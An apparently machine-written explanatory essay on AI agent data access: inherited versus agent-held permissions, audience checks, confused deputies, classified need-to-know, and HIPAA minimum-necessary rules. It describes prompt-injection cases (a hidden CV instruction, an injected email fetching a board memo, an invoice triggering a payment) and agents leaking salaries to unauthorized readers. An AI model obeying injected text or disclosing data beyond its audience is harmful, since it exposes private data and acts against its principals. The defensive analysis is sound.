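# Should an AI Agent Use Its User's Data Access or Have Its Own?

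## What it means for an agent to inherit access or hold its own

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or sending messages, through tools. To be useful to a person or a company, an agent has to read some of their data, and the systems that store the data check whether it is allowed to. The agent can use the access of the person it is serving, or an administrator can give it its own account and permissions. A designer can also combine the two, so that the agent reads only what both it and the person are allowed to read. The choice determines how much the agent can reach and whose name appears in the logs.

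Inherited access does not determine who may see what the agent writes. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The CFO may read salary data, but some other members of the channel may not. Because the agent works with the CFO's permissions, it can look up salaries to answer a question and then post them where everyone in the channel will read them. The lookups themselves are authorized, since the CFO could have made them by hand. South connects the problem to OAuth, the common standard for letting software act on a person's account, which was designed for one person lending access to one program. An agent in a group has no standard way to work out which permissions all the members share.

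The CFO's case involves three questions that are easier to answer separately: whose authority the agent reads under, how much of that authority the task needs, and who will see the result. The usual answer to the second is *least privilege*, the principle that a program or person should get only the access the task needs. An agent answering a question about travel spending does not need the salary table, whoever asks. But if someone in the channel asks why payroll costs rose in March, the agent does need the salary table, and even if it reads nothing else, it will show salaries to people who are not allowed to see them. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the general point that permission for one step of an agent's work does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it on.

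### Borrowed access

With *inherited access*, the agent can read whatever the user it is serving can read. The main argument for it is that the permissions already exist. A company has already decided which employees may open which folders, and an agent that follows those decisions needs no second set of rules. If Dana loses access to a folder on Tuesday, her agent loses it too. The blog post *To impersonate, or not to impersonate?* (usize, 2026) quotes the writer Christian Posta in favour: "Let the agent inherit the user's credentials and work inside familiar guardrails." Posta imagines a marketing agent that uses one employee's logins to pull sales leads, run a campaign and report on it. He concedes that this spreads her credentials around, but thinks it works today and respects the boundaries already in place. Inherited access also has a security benefit, since an employee cannot use the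 agent to read anything she could not open herself.

The drawback is breadth. A CFO's access covers a whole job, and one question needs a sliver of it.

Inherited access can run on two kinds of credential, and people often confuse the credential with the access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, gives the usual definitions. Under *impersonation*, the agent uses the user's credentials and is "indistinguishable from" the user to other systems. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and acts for the user under a credential that names both of them and can carry less than the user's full access. (The credential is typically an *access token*, which a service checks before it allows a request.) With delegation, an agent could therefore read everything Dana can read and still appear in the logs as Dana's agent. In practice, many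 agents are not identified this way. South describes logs in which an agent's requests look the same as its user's, so an investigator cannot tell which of them opened a file.

### Access of its own

With *agent-held access*, the agent has its own account and permissions, which an administrator grants and which don't depend on who is asking. An account that belongs to software rather than a person is called a *service account*.

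Giving an agent its own access suits work that has no single user behind it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), which explains a product that puts the company's Claude model into shared chat channels, contrasts "single player" use, where one person connects personal accounts to an assistant, with "multiplayer" use, where many people talk to the same agent. If twelve people in a channel can all give the agent work and it borrows their access, what it can access changes with each speaker. Unattended work raises a similar difficulty. South's example is an agent that sets up a new employee over several days or weeks, ordering hardware and enrolling the person in benefits, long after the manager who started the process has logged off and their short-lived tokens have expired.

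A separate account also gives a separate audit trail. Anthropic says that in Claude Tag's channels, posts come from the Claude app and proposed code changes carry the name of Claude's own GitHub account. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner, and logs that record the agent, the role it used and any user it was working for. Microsoft says an investigation after an incident stalls, even with complete logs, when nobody has settled whether the agent acts as itself, as the user or as some mixture.

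The same guidance describes how an agent with its own access ends up with too much. A team gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone adds write permissions, usually more than the job requires, and nobody removes the excess. Inherited access at least starts from decisions someone made about a particular person, while an agent's own access depends on how carefully an administrator set it up.

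Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission is stricter, and some policies depend on it. The blog post by usize describes an HR agent that only some employees may use to change records, regardless of whether they could change those records by other means. That rule depends on both the employee and the agent, so neither one's permissions can express it alone.

### Dana, Omar and Priya

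Suppose Dana is a company's CFO, Omar is its head of HR and Priya is an analyst there. They share a channel with an agent, and the company has three documents. A document's *reader set*, written R below, is the set of people who may read it.

- R(budget summary) = {Dana, Omar, Priya}
- R(salary table) = {Dana, Omar}
- R(board memo) = {Dana}

Dana asks the agent a question in the channel, and the agent posts its answer there. What information could that answer expose to Priya that she isn't allowed to read?

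If the agent uses Dana's access, it can open all three documents, so both the salary table and the board memo can reach Priya. The memo can also reach Omar, who has no right to it either. If the agent instead has its own access, and an administrator has granted it only the summary and the salary table, it can't open the memo, but the table can still reach Priya. Requiring both Dana and the agent to have permission is stricter in general, but here it gives the same result as agent-held access, because Dana can already read everything the agent can.

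An *audience check* tests whether everyone who will see an output may read every source used to make it. With this check, only the summary can go into an answer for the channel, and Priya sees nothing she isn't allowed to read.

The results change if Priya is the one who asks.

| Design | Can reach Priya improperly when Dana asks | Can reach Priya improperly when Priya asks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited access | Salary table and board memo | Nothing |
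| Agent-held access (summary and salary table) | Salary table | Salary table |
| User and agent must both have permission | Salary table | Nothing |
| Any of these with an audience check | Nothing | Nothing |

These results are upper limits on what the agent could reveal. A model might read the salary table without disclosing the figures to Priya, but that would depend on its judgement, not on the access rules. The result for an agent with its own access also depends on what the administrator grants it. Access to the budget summary alone would have kept the salary table from Priya without any further check, but the agent could not have helped Dana and Omar with salaries. This is consistent with South's advice that an agent's permissions should match those of the people who will receive its output. The narrower grant would no longer be enough if someone with fewer rights than Priya joined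 the channel.

### The confused deputy

When Priya asks for the salary table and the agent fetches it using its own access, she gets data she could not have opened herself. The agent is then what computer security has long called a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who doesn't have it.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory. The directory also held the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer typed the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the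 compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let it overwrite the bills.

Each part of the system had worked as designed. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler serving "two masters." It had the company's authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but no way to specify which authority applied to a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the fix became unwieldy. Hardy preferred the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer who wanted output in a certain file would then have to give the compiler the right to write there, and this customer had no such right for the billing file.

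An agent with its own access is in much the same position as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with no right to the HR database who asks an agent for all employee salaries. The agent has that right because it does administrative work, so it answers. In the paper's notation, the warning sign is a list of permissions that includes (agent, database) but not (user, database). Requiring both permissions stops this attack, since Priya's request for the salary table fails because she lacks access herself.

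Inherited access stops it too, provided that the request really comes from the user. That condition fails under *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. If Dana's agent reads an outsider's email and follows a hidden instruction to look up the board memo, the memo's access check passes because the agent is working with Dana's authority as CFO.

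David C doubts that anyone can fix this as programmers fixed the older kind of confused deputy. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority is often spread across several programs. In its worked example, a user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent hands to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. David C recommends limits outside the model and cites a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

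None of this explains what happened to the CFO in South's example. A defence against confused deputies will not detect a problem there, because Dana is entitled to the salary table, she asked for it (or for something that required it), and nobody tricked the agent.

### Checking the audience

The CFO's case needs a limit on what an authorized reader can do with information after reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this "putting strings on information". Their example is a tax adviser, who needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted this. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications.

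For an agent, the rule can be written in one line. An output made from a set of sources S may go to an audience G, the people who will see it, only if

G ⊆ R(s) for every source s in S,

that is, only if the audience is contained in the reader set of each source. In the shared channel G is {Dana, Omar, Priya}. The salary table fails because Priya is in G and not in its reader set. If Dana asks the same question in a private chat, G is {Dana} and all three documents pass. In a conversation between Dana and Omar the summary and the table pass and the memo does not. Each added source can only shrink the permitted audience, and each added person can only shrink the list of permitted sources.

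*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) applies the same test to an agent's memory of past conversations. The agent stores each fact with a list of the people present at the time, and may recall the fact only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. When the software cannot identify who is present, it assumes that everyone is and releases only public facts. No forbidden fact got through in 79 synthetic scenarios, but Liu acknowledges that this follows from the design, because a membership test does not depend on how a model behaves. The trial therefore shows that the code applied the rule, but is much weaker evidence of how well the rule would work in a company with outdated membership lists.

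The access check has to come before the model reads the source. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) argues that filtering the answer is too late, because the model has already read the forbidden fact, even if the answer looks acceptable. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, also puts the check before the model reads the source. When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob and copy Charlie, the assistant should retrieve only what all three may read. For a shared document, the audience is everyone who can open it, including people who did not help write it.

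Applied strictly, the rule blocks a great deal, because it depends only on an answer's sources and not on its content. It would stop the agent from telling the channel that payroll is on budget if the agent had consulted the salary table to find out. It would also have blocked the budget summary, since any payroll total in that document presumably came from the salary table, which Priya is not allowed to read. She can read the total only because someone decided that it was fit to release. Such a decision is called *declassification*, which means authorising the release of data to people its label would exclude. Without such decisions, an organisation could hardly publish its own accounts.

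Bhatt and colleagues let the assistant use material that Bob cannot read if Alice explicitly consents and will review the draft before it goes out. If the assistant sends mail by itself, it must leave that material out. Alice's consent seems enough for her own mailbox. It is less clear that Dana's consent would be enough for the salary table, because it holds other people's pay and she may be allowed to read it but not release it.

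## Need-to-know rules for classified information

If Dana may read the salary table but not release it, someone else has to decide who sees it. Governments wrote rules for this situation long before AI agents existed. In the United States, these rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification, cited the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

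The order sorts secrets into levels by the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave."

### Who may read, and who decides

A person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a *need-to-know*. The clearance and the agreement each cover many documents, but need-to-know is narrower. The order defines it as a determination that someone requires "specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle someone to read any particular Top Secret document.

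The order places that determination within the executive branch but doesn't specify who makes it. An earlier order from 1995, *Access to Classified Information*, assigns it to an authorized holder, meaning someone who already has the information legitimately. Suppose a colleague asks Ruth, an intelligence analyst, for a report. Ruth has to confirm who he is, check his clearance and judge whether his work requires this report. The minimum necessary rule for US health data requires a similar judgement.

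Permission to read classified information therefore does not include permission to share it. Ruth may be entitled to read the report and still commit an unauthorized disclosure by giving it to a cleared colleague who does not need it. She can face sanctions even if she was merely negligent. The order also defines access broadly, as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information." By that definition, Priya gains access to salaries when the agent posts them where she can read them, even if she never looks.

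The order applies its conditions to persons and treats software separately. Agencies must have procedures to ensure that their automated systems "prevent access by unauthorized persons." On a plain reading, an AI agent would count as one of those systems and could not have a need-to-know of its own. Compliance would depend on which people can learn classified information through the agent.

The order also requires anyone who summarizes, paraphrases or restates classified information to carry the source's markings forward to the new document. If there are several sources, the writer must list them and use the longest period of classification among them. Agencies must also mark which portions of a document are classified, so a writer who draws only on unclassified paragraphs need not classify the result.

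### Bell–LaPadula

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, turned rules of this kind into a mathematical model that a computer could enforce. In the model every file and every running program has a label with two parts. One is a level, such as Secret. The other is a set of *compartments*, which are subject areas that need separate approval. A label (L₁, C₁) *dominates* another label (L₂, C₂) if

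L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂,

that is, if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other label's compartments. Two rules follow.

- **No read up:** a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- **No write down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

Suppose Ruth has a Secret clearance and approval for a compartment called SHIPS. A convoy schedule has the label (Secret, {SHIPS}), and a notice for harbour staff has the label (Confidential, ∅), with no compartments. Ruth starts a program at her full clearance and asks it to update the notice from the schedule. The program can open the schedule because its label is the same as the schedule's. The system stops it from writing to the notice because Confidential is below Secret and the notice lacks the SHIPS compartment.

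The program could not add even a single line to the notice telling staff to keep berth 4 clear on Tuesday. If Ruth started again at Confidential, the program could write to the notice but could no longer open the schedule.

The model relies on cleared people to keep secrets, but not on the programs they run, so the no-write-down rule restricts Ruth's programs even though she could remember the berth number and type it in herself. Her editor might contain hidden code that copies whatever she opens into a file that an outsider can read. The code could still run, but the rule would stop it from putting the copy in such a file. The same reasoning applies to an agent that follows instructions from a prompt injection. CaMeL and Fides, two recent systems that track labels inside AI agents, build on this reasoning.

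The "no write down" rule is also a form of audience check. If a program reads file *a* and then writes file *b*, the label of *b* must dominate the program's label, which must dominate the label of *a*. Anyone cleared for *b* is therefore also cleared for *a*, so R(b) ⊆ R(a) to the extent that labels determine who can read each file.

Labels do not fully capture need-to-know, however, because thousands of people may share a label while only a few of them need a given file. Bell and LaPadula therefore also required each access to appear in a table of individual permissions, which file owners control in many systems. This protection is weaker than a label because it does not carry over to copies. If Ruth's program copies the schedule into another file with the same label, and Sam has permission to open that file, he can read the schedule even though no one has judged whether he needs it. The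 same can happen with Dana and Priya if their company has no levels, only lists of who may open what. Giving every list its own compartment would prevent this, but it would require a very large number of compartments.

Strict labelling also raises the classification of information, since one Secret paragraph among forty unclassified ones makes the whole report Secret, along with anything written from it. Bell and LaPadula exempted *trusted* programs from the rule against writing down, so those programs could release information at a lower level. For people, the Obama administration's order reserves that decision for the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority, so Ruth can't lower a label just because the result would be useful.

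### Originator control

Under the order, an agency that receives classified information may normally pass it to another agency without asking permission from the agency that produced it, provided the new recipients meet the three conditions for access. The agency that produced the information can require prior authorization by marking the information accordingly. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON, short for "originator controlled."

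Say the CIA gives a report to an analyst at the State Department, and the analyst wants to quote a paragraph in a memo for the Treasury. The Treasury officials have clearances and need the information for their work. Normally the analyst could judge their need and send the memo, but the marking means the analyst has to ask the CIA first, however strong the case for sending it. The restriction still applies when text from the report is copied into a new memo.

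Originator control (ORCON) offers one answer to the question about Dana's consent. Bhatt and colleagues would accept the sender's consent, but an ORCON-style rule would send the request to whoever produced the material. For the salary table, that would probably be Omar, as head of HR, regardless of Dana's seniority. An agent could draft the answer and post it only if Omar agreed.

This takes time, and it gives the originator a veto. The order limits the veto by treating the Department of Defense as a single agency for most purposes, so a report can move between the Army and the Navy without a request at each step. A company that adopted the idea would similarly have to decide whether to treat finance and HR as separate originators or as one.

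### Harmless items that become sensitive together

Labels and originator markings attach to individual pieces of information, but sometimes the connection between pieces is sensitive. The order lets officials classify a *compilation* of unclassified items if the combination reveals an association or relationship that would qualify as secret and that the individual items don't reveal. For example, a fuel delivery, a cancelled holiday and a block booking at a hotel near a port might each be unremarkable but could together reveal the date a unit will leave.

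Suppose the company's budget summary gives payroll costs by department, and its staff directory shows that Omar is the only person in HR. Priya is allowed to read both documents. An agent that combines them for her works out Omar's salary without opening the salary table.

The audience check would allow this answer, because it tests each source separately and Priya is allowed to read both. Bell–LaPadula has the same limitation, since combining two unclassified labels gives an unclassified label. The check can block an answer that uses a forbidden source, but it can't show that an answer built from permitted sources is harmless.

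People could always make such connections, but it took effort. An agent can search hundreds of documents to answer one question, and nobody may have considered what those documents reveal together. A designer can restrict particular combinations, such as departmental payroll with headcount, but only if someone thinks of them in advance. For other combinations, a person has to review the result, much as officials must under the classification system.

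### The Teixeira leak

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. He pleaded guilty to six counts, as reported in DW's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2024). He disclosed hundreds of pages of documents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

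Teixeira was an IT specialist who helped maintain classified computers at an intelligence unit. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he had a Top Secret clearance that extended to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category used for intelligence sources and methods. For maintenance work, he also had an account on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communication System, a Top Secret network. The account let him read the intelligence stored there. The report says IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence it contains.

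Many people in the unit thought otherwise, and some believed that a clearance and an account gave them approval to examine anything they could find on the network. The unit had added to the confusion by encouraging IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings included more highly classified information than that purpose required, and they made it harder to question whether someone like Teixeira needed what he was reading.

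Colleagues repeatedly questioned Teixeira's viewing of intelligence. In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence content and told his supervisor, who made no written record. On 15 September a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred the note and to stop "all research where he did not have a need to know," but nobody checked that he had shredded it. In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing, appeared to cite material he had no reason to know, and was again ordered to stop. In January 2023 a colleague found him reading intelligence again. Security officials eventually heard a much reduced version of the concerns, but did not receive the memos that recorded them.

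His superiors correctly judged what he needed to know, but nobody restricted his account to match, so he could still read the same intelligence after each order. The checks on removing information were also weak. At night a three-person crew could be alone in the facility, and the unit had no controls to monitor what anyone printed.

The inspector general also found a fault in the rule itself. Most guidance makes the person granting access responsible for need-to-know. That works when a colleague asks Ruth for a report she is holding, but Teixeira fetched documents from a network without anyone handing them to him. The inspector general calls the older approach "insufficient" for the growing volume of digital information, and endorses a wider version that is already in some of the rules for SCI. Under it, people seeking information also have a duty to acquire only what is essential to their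 own work.

An agent also fetches its own material, so if it has Dana's permissions or a broad account of its own, no holder checks whether a question requires the board memo. Designers have to build that check into the retrieval software or give the agent narrower access before it starts. An agent is also harder to restrict than an IT specialist in one respect. The specialist can often repair a server without reading its files, but an agent has to read a file to summarise it.

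Bell–LaPadula on its own would have done little to stop Teixeira. His clearance satisfied the "no read up" rule wherever his compartments matched, and the "no write down" rule doesn't stop a person from retyping a document or carrying a printout home. Tighter individual permissions would have helped more. But the Air Force Inspector General identifies his alleged deliberate actions as the primary cause of the leak, and estimates only that proper reporting could have shortened the leak by several months.

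The U.S. Air Force disciplined 15 people after an unauthorized disclosure. In *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, it promised better enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and paper records, and called clearance levels and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts." It added that it still had to get the right information to the right people at the right time.

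### The cost of withholding

The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies had held pieces of information about the September 2001 plot that nobody put together. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and that March it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, weeks before both took part in the attack on the Pentagon.

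In its 2004 report the commission criticised the culture of need-to-know and called for one of "need-to-share." It objected that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst often can't tell that a report matters until they read it alongside another one. The commission also noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The hijackers' case shows that refusing to share information, or failing to pass it on, can also harm people. It doesn't show that the formal rules were to blame for every failure, since officials could have put both men on the watchlist under the existing rules.

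Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2009, adopted the commission's argument. It gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" information to one another and separated *discovery*, learning that a document exists, from *retrieval*, getting its contents. Authorized staff should generally be able to discover material relevant to their work and request it. The agency holding the material was to presume that the requester had a need-to-know, and it needed a reason to refuse, such as protecting a source. Exceptionally sensitive material could be exempt from discovery.

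The directive kept need-to-know but moved the burden of proof. An agent could follow the same pattern. If Priya asks why payroll rose, the agent might tell her that HR has a document on the subject, which the agent hasn't read, and offer to ask Omar for access. That wouldn't suit every case, because the title of a board memo about closing an office would reveal most of what the memo is meant to keep secret.

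Some provisions of the Obama administration's order also favor sharing. When there is significant doubt about whether information needs classification, officials must leave it unclassified, and agencies must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head may disclose even originator-controlled material to people without clearances, but must disclose as little as possible and tell the originator promptly.

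The classification system is slow to correct excessive secrecy. ISOO reports that the panel that hears final appeals over classification has more than 1,200 cases waiting, and that over half of them arose because an agency missed its deadline for a decision. An agent that holds back every doubtful answer until a person approves it could build up a similar backlog.

### AI systems in classified settings

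Public US policy on AI in national security does not yet explain how need-to-know applies to an agent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and protect the confidentiality of their AI systems, but it does not mention need-to-know. It also orders a policy on AI governance for national security systems within 90 days, as well as a classified annex, and either could contain a need-to-know rule for agents. Meanwhile, the general rules in Executive Order 13526 still apply.

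The memorandum also orders exchanges of AI data and models that staff can reach across several separately secured networks. These exchanges could help agencies combine what they know, as the 9/11 Commission wanted. They also make compilation a more pressing problem, because a system drawing on several networks can connect items that separate teams judged harmless.

Some AI agents have already reached defence networks. In October 2026, Collins reported in *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* that an Accenture contractor had linked an agent to a secure Pentagon network and had then transferred data to a website considered high-risk. The article advised readers to stop giving AI agents their credentials.

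The Pentagon is also using AI to help decide what information is classified. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. Feinberg complained in the memo that incorrect classifications trap "vital data in stovepipes." An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the department was rolling out the system by late November.

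ACME manages labels and does not determine whether a particular reader needs a document, but the access controls in this section depend on accurate labels. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that AI could reduce human errors in classification but might also make mistakes faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from declassified fragments. If a tool marks a Secret paragraph as unclassified, an agent can pass it to an uncleared reader without breaking either of Bell and LaPadula's rules.

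## The HIPAA minimum necessary rule

Under need-to-know, whoever holds a document makes most of the decisions about who may see it. US rules on health records require organisations to make many of those decisions in advance, for whole groups of staff and types of disclosure. Someone setting up an AI agent has to make similar decisions in advance.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule to implement the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule applies to *covered entities*, mainly health insurers and most health-care providers, and protects information that identifies a patient. Its *minimum necessary* standard, in section 164.502(b) of the federal regulations, requires an organisation that uses, discloses or requests health information to make "reasonable efforts" to limit it to the minimum needed for the purpose.

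A hospital *uses* information when its own staff read it or share it internally. It *discloses* information by sending it to someone outside, such as an insurer. The duties differ, and an agent can go from using information to disclosing it within one task.

### What an organisation has to do

Section 164.514(d) of eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out the detailed duties. For uses of health information, a hospital must identify which people or classes of staff need access, which categories of information they need, and any conditions on their access. It must then make reasonable efforts to hold staff to those limits.

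HHS gave examples in its commentary on the original rule, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reprints in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A hospital could let on-duty nurses see everything about the patients on their ward. An insurer could let its analysts work freely with aggregate claims but require a manager's documented approval before they open an individual member's claims.

An organisation's duties for disclosures depend on how often it makes them. If a hospital sends the same kind of letter every day, it can write a standard protocol that lists what the letter may contain, and nobody has to review each one. For unusual disclosures, it must have written criteria and review each request individually. The same distinction applies when it requests information from other covered entities.

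An organisation may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified needing all of it. It can write that justification into a policy in advance, and HHS does not require a separate justification for each patient's record.

The standard has six exceptions. It does not apply to:

- disclosures to a health-care provider for treatment, or requests by a provider for treatment
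- disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has formally authorized
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses and disclosures that another law requires
- uses and disclosures that an organisation must make to comply with HIPAA's own rules

### Why treatment is exempt

HHS originally proposed to apply the standard to treatment too, and to have organisations judge each use individually as far as their technology allowed. Many doctors and hospitals objected that the proposal was unworkable in daily practice and would cause medical errors, according to the commentary in Bricker Graydon. A doctor who sends a record to a colleague cannot know exactly what the colleague will need to make a diagnosis. Some also feared that staff would produce several versions of a record, or summaries that left out something crucial.

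The 9/11 Commission raised the same objection to need-to-know. HHS accepted the doctors' argument and exempted disclosures to providers for treatment. Some commenters wanted to keep the limit for mental health information, arguing that other doctors do not need it. HHS declined to keep it for disclosures, because a patient's mental health can affect how other conditions should be treated.

The exemption covers disclosures to providers and requests by them, but not uses inside a hospital, even for treatment. For those uses, HHS replaced case-by-case judgement with policies based on staff roles. The difference may be small in practice, because *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, HHS's guidance, says that a hospital may give doctors and nurses access to entire records "as needed". But the hospital has to state this in its policy and justify it. A surgeon's access to full charts therefore depends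 on what the hospital decided about surgeons, and the hospital could decide differently about software.

### A consultation and a letter to an insurer

Suppose Nadia, a cardiologist, is about to see Walter, who has been fainting. Her agent runs on the hospital's computers and uses her access. It reads Walter's full chart, which includes heart tests, a list of medicines, a diagnosis of depression and a note about his divorce. It also requests records from a clinic in another city that treated him. After the consultation, it sends a summary to his family doctor and drafts a letter asking his insurer to approve a heart scan.

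| Step | How HIPAA classifies it | What limits the information |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Walter's chart at Nadia's hospital | Use for treatment | The hospital's policy for her role, which can allow the whole chart |
| Requesting records from the other clinic | Request by a provider for treatment | Exempt |
| Sending a summary to the family doctor | Disclosure to a provider for treatment | Exempt |
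| Writing to the insurer | Disclosure for payment | The minimum needed for the insurer's decision |

The agent has good reason to read widely before the consultation. Some antidepressants can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the drug Walter takes for depression could explain why he faints. An agent that opened only the cardiology notes might miss the cause.

The insurer only has to decide whether to pay for the scan. It probably needs Walter's symptoms, the results of earlier heart tests and Nadia's reason for wanting this scan. It doesn't need to know about his divorce, and it needs to know about his depression only if that bears on the request. Nadia can read all of this because she treats Walter, but the letter has a different purpose and reader, so her access shouldn't determine what goes in it. If the agent includes everything she may read, it could disclose far more than the rule allows,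 even if it opens only files she is allowed to see.

A better measure would be the hospital's protocol for scan requests, if it has one. The hospital could have the agent write the letter in a separate session where it can open only the items the protocol lists. The full chart would still be available in the consultation, but nothing from it would carry over into the letter by accident. Nadia could then add a fact the protocol missed.

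The strict audience check from the first section would handle this case badly. The insurer has no right to read Walter's chart, so the check would block any letter that drew on it. HIPAA allows the letter and limits what it reveals. To express that limit, a reader set has to cover single items of information and depend on the purpose of sending them. Write R(s, p) for everyone who may receive item s for purpose p. A letter may then go to an audience G for purpose p only if

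G ⊆ R(s, p) for every item s that the letter reveals.

The insurer belongs to R(heart test, scan approval) but not, ordinarily, to R(depression diagnosis, scan approval). If Walter later claimed for treatment of his depression, the same insurer could receive the diagnosis for that purpose. A list of who may read what would have to include the purpose to distinguish these two cases.

The insurer's form might ask for the full chart. As a covered entity, the insurer must limit what it requests, and the hospital may treat its request as the minimum necessary when that is reasonable. HHS says the hospital may always decide for itself instead. In its original commentary, HHS called a request for a whole record a presumptive violation unless a documented policy justifies it. An agent that automatically sends whatever a form asks for would give up the hospital's chance to object.

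### When an AI vendor is a business associate

Many hospitals will buy an agent rather than build one. The vendor may then be a *business associate*, which is broadly an outside company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits health information on a covered entity's behalf. A vendor whose servers process Walter's chart fits that description. Encryption doesn't usually change this. ITECS's *HIPAA and AI in 2026* (2026), a guide from an IT company, cites HHS guidance that a cloud provider storing patient data is generally a business associate even if it can't read the data. A vendor generally isn't a business associate if it only sells software for the hospital to run itself and never receives patient data.

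Under the regulations in the eCFR, the hospital needs a written contract with any vendor that is a business associate, and the contract must set out what the vendor may do with the information. With narrow exceptions, the contract can't permit anything that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. The vendor must safeguard the data, report any use that the contract doesn't allow, and make its relevant records available to HHS. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the data if feasible. A vendor that receives charts to draft letters can't use them to develop an unrelated product unless the contract and the Privacy Rule both allow it.

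The vendor must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, so if its agent sends Walter's chart to a language model that another company hosts, that company must accept them too. The restrictions follow the data from company to company, as an originator-control marking does, but each company agrees to them in advance instead of getting permission each time it shares the data.

The minimum necessary standard applies directly to business associates, and the treatment exemption may not help them much, because it covers disclosures to health-care providers and a software company normally isn't one. In its commentary, HHS says a hospital could, for example, write a protocol describing the subset of information it will send to transcription services. On a plain reading, an AI vendor is in the same position. If Nadia's agent ran on a vendor's servers, reading the chart would also disclose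 it to the vendor, and the hospital would have to decide how much of the chart the vendor needed. The hospital might reasonably decide on the whole chart, since the agent is preparing a consultation, but it would have to justify that in its policy.

A vendor can sign a contract with every required term and still supply an agent that copies a depression diagnosis into a letter about a heart scan. ITECS similarly warns that an agreement doesn't make an unsafe workflow compliant.

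### The security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital

A policy that limits access by role protects patients only if staff accounts have the same limits. In 2018 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital reported that security guards in its emergency department had been looking at patient records. HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023) says 23 guards had used their own logins to open 419 people's records without a job-related purpose. The records included names, addresses, dates of birth, insurance details and some notes on treatment.

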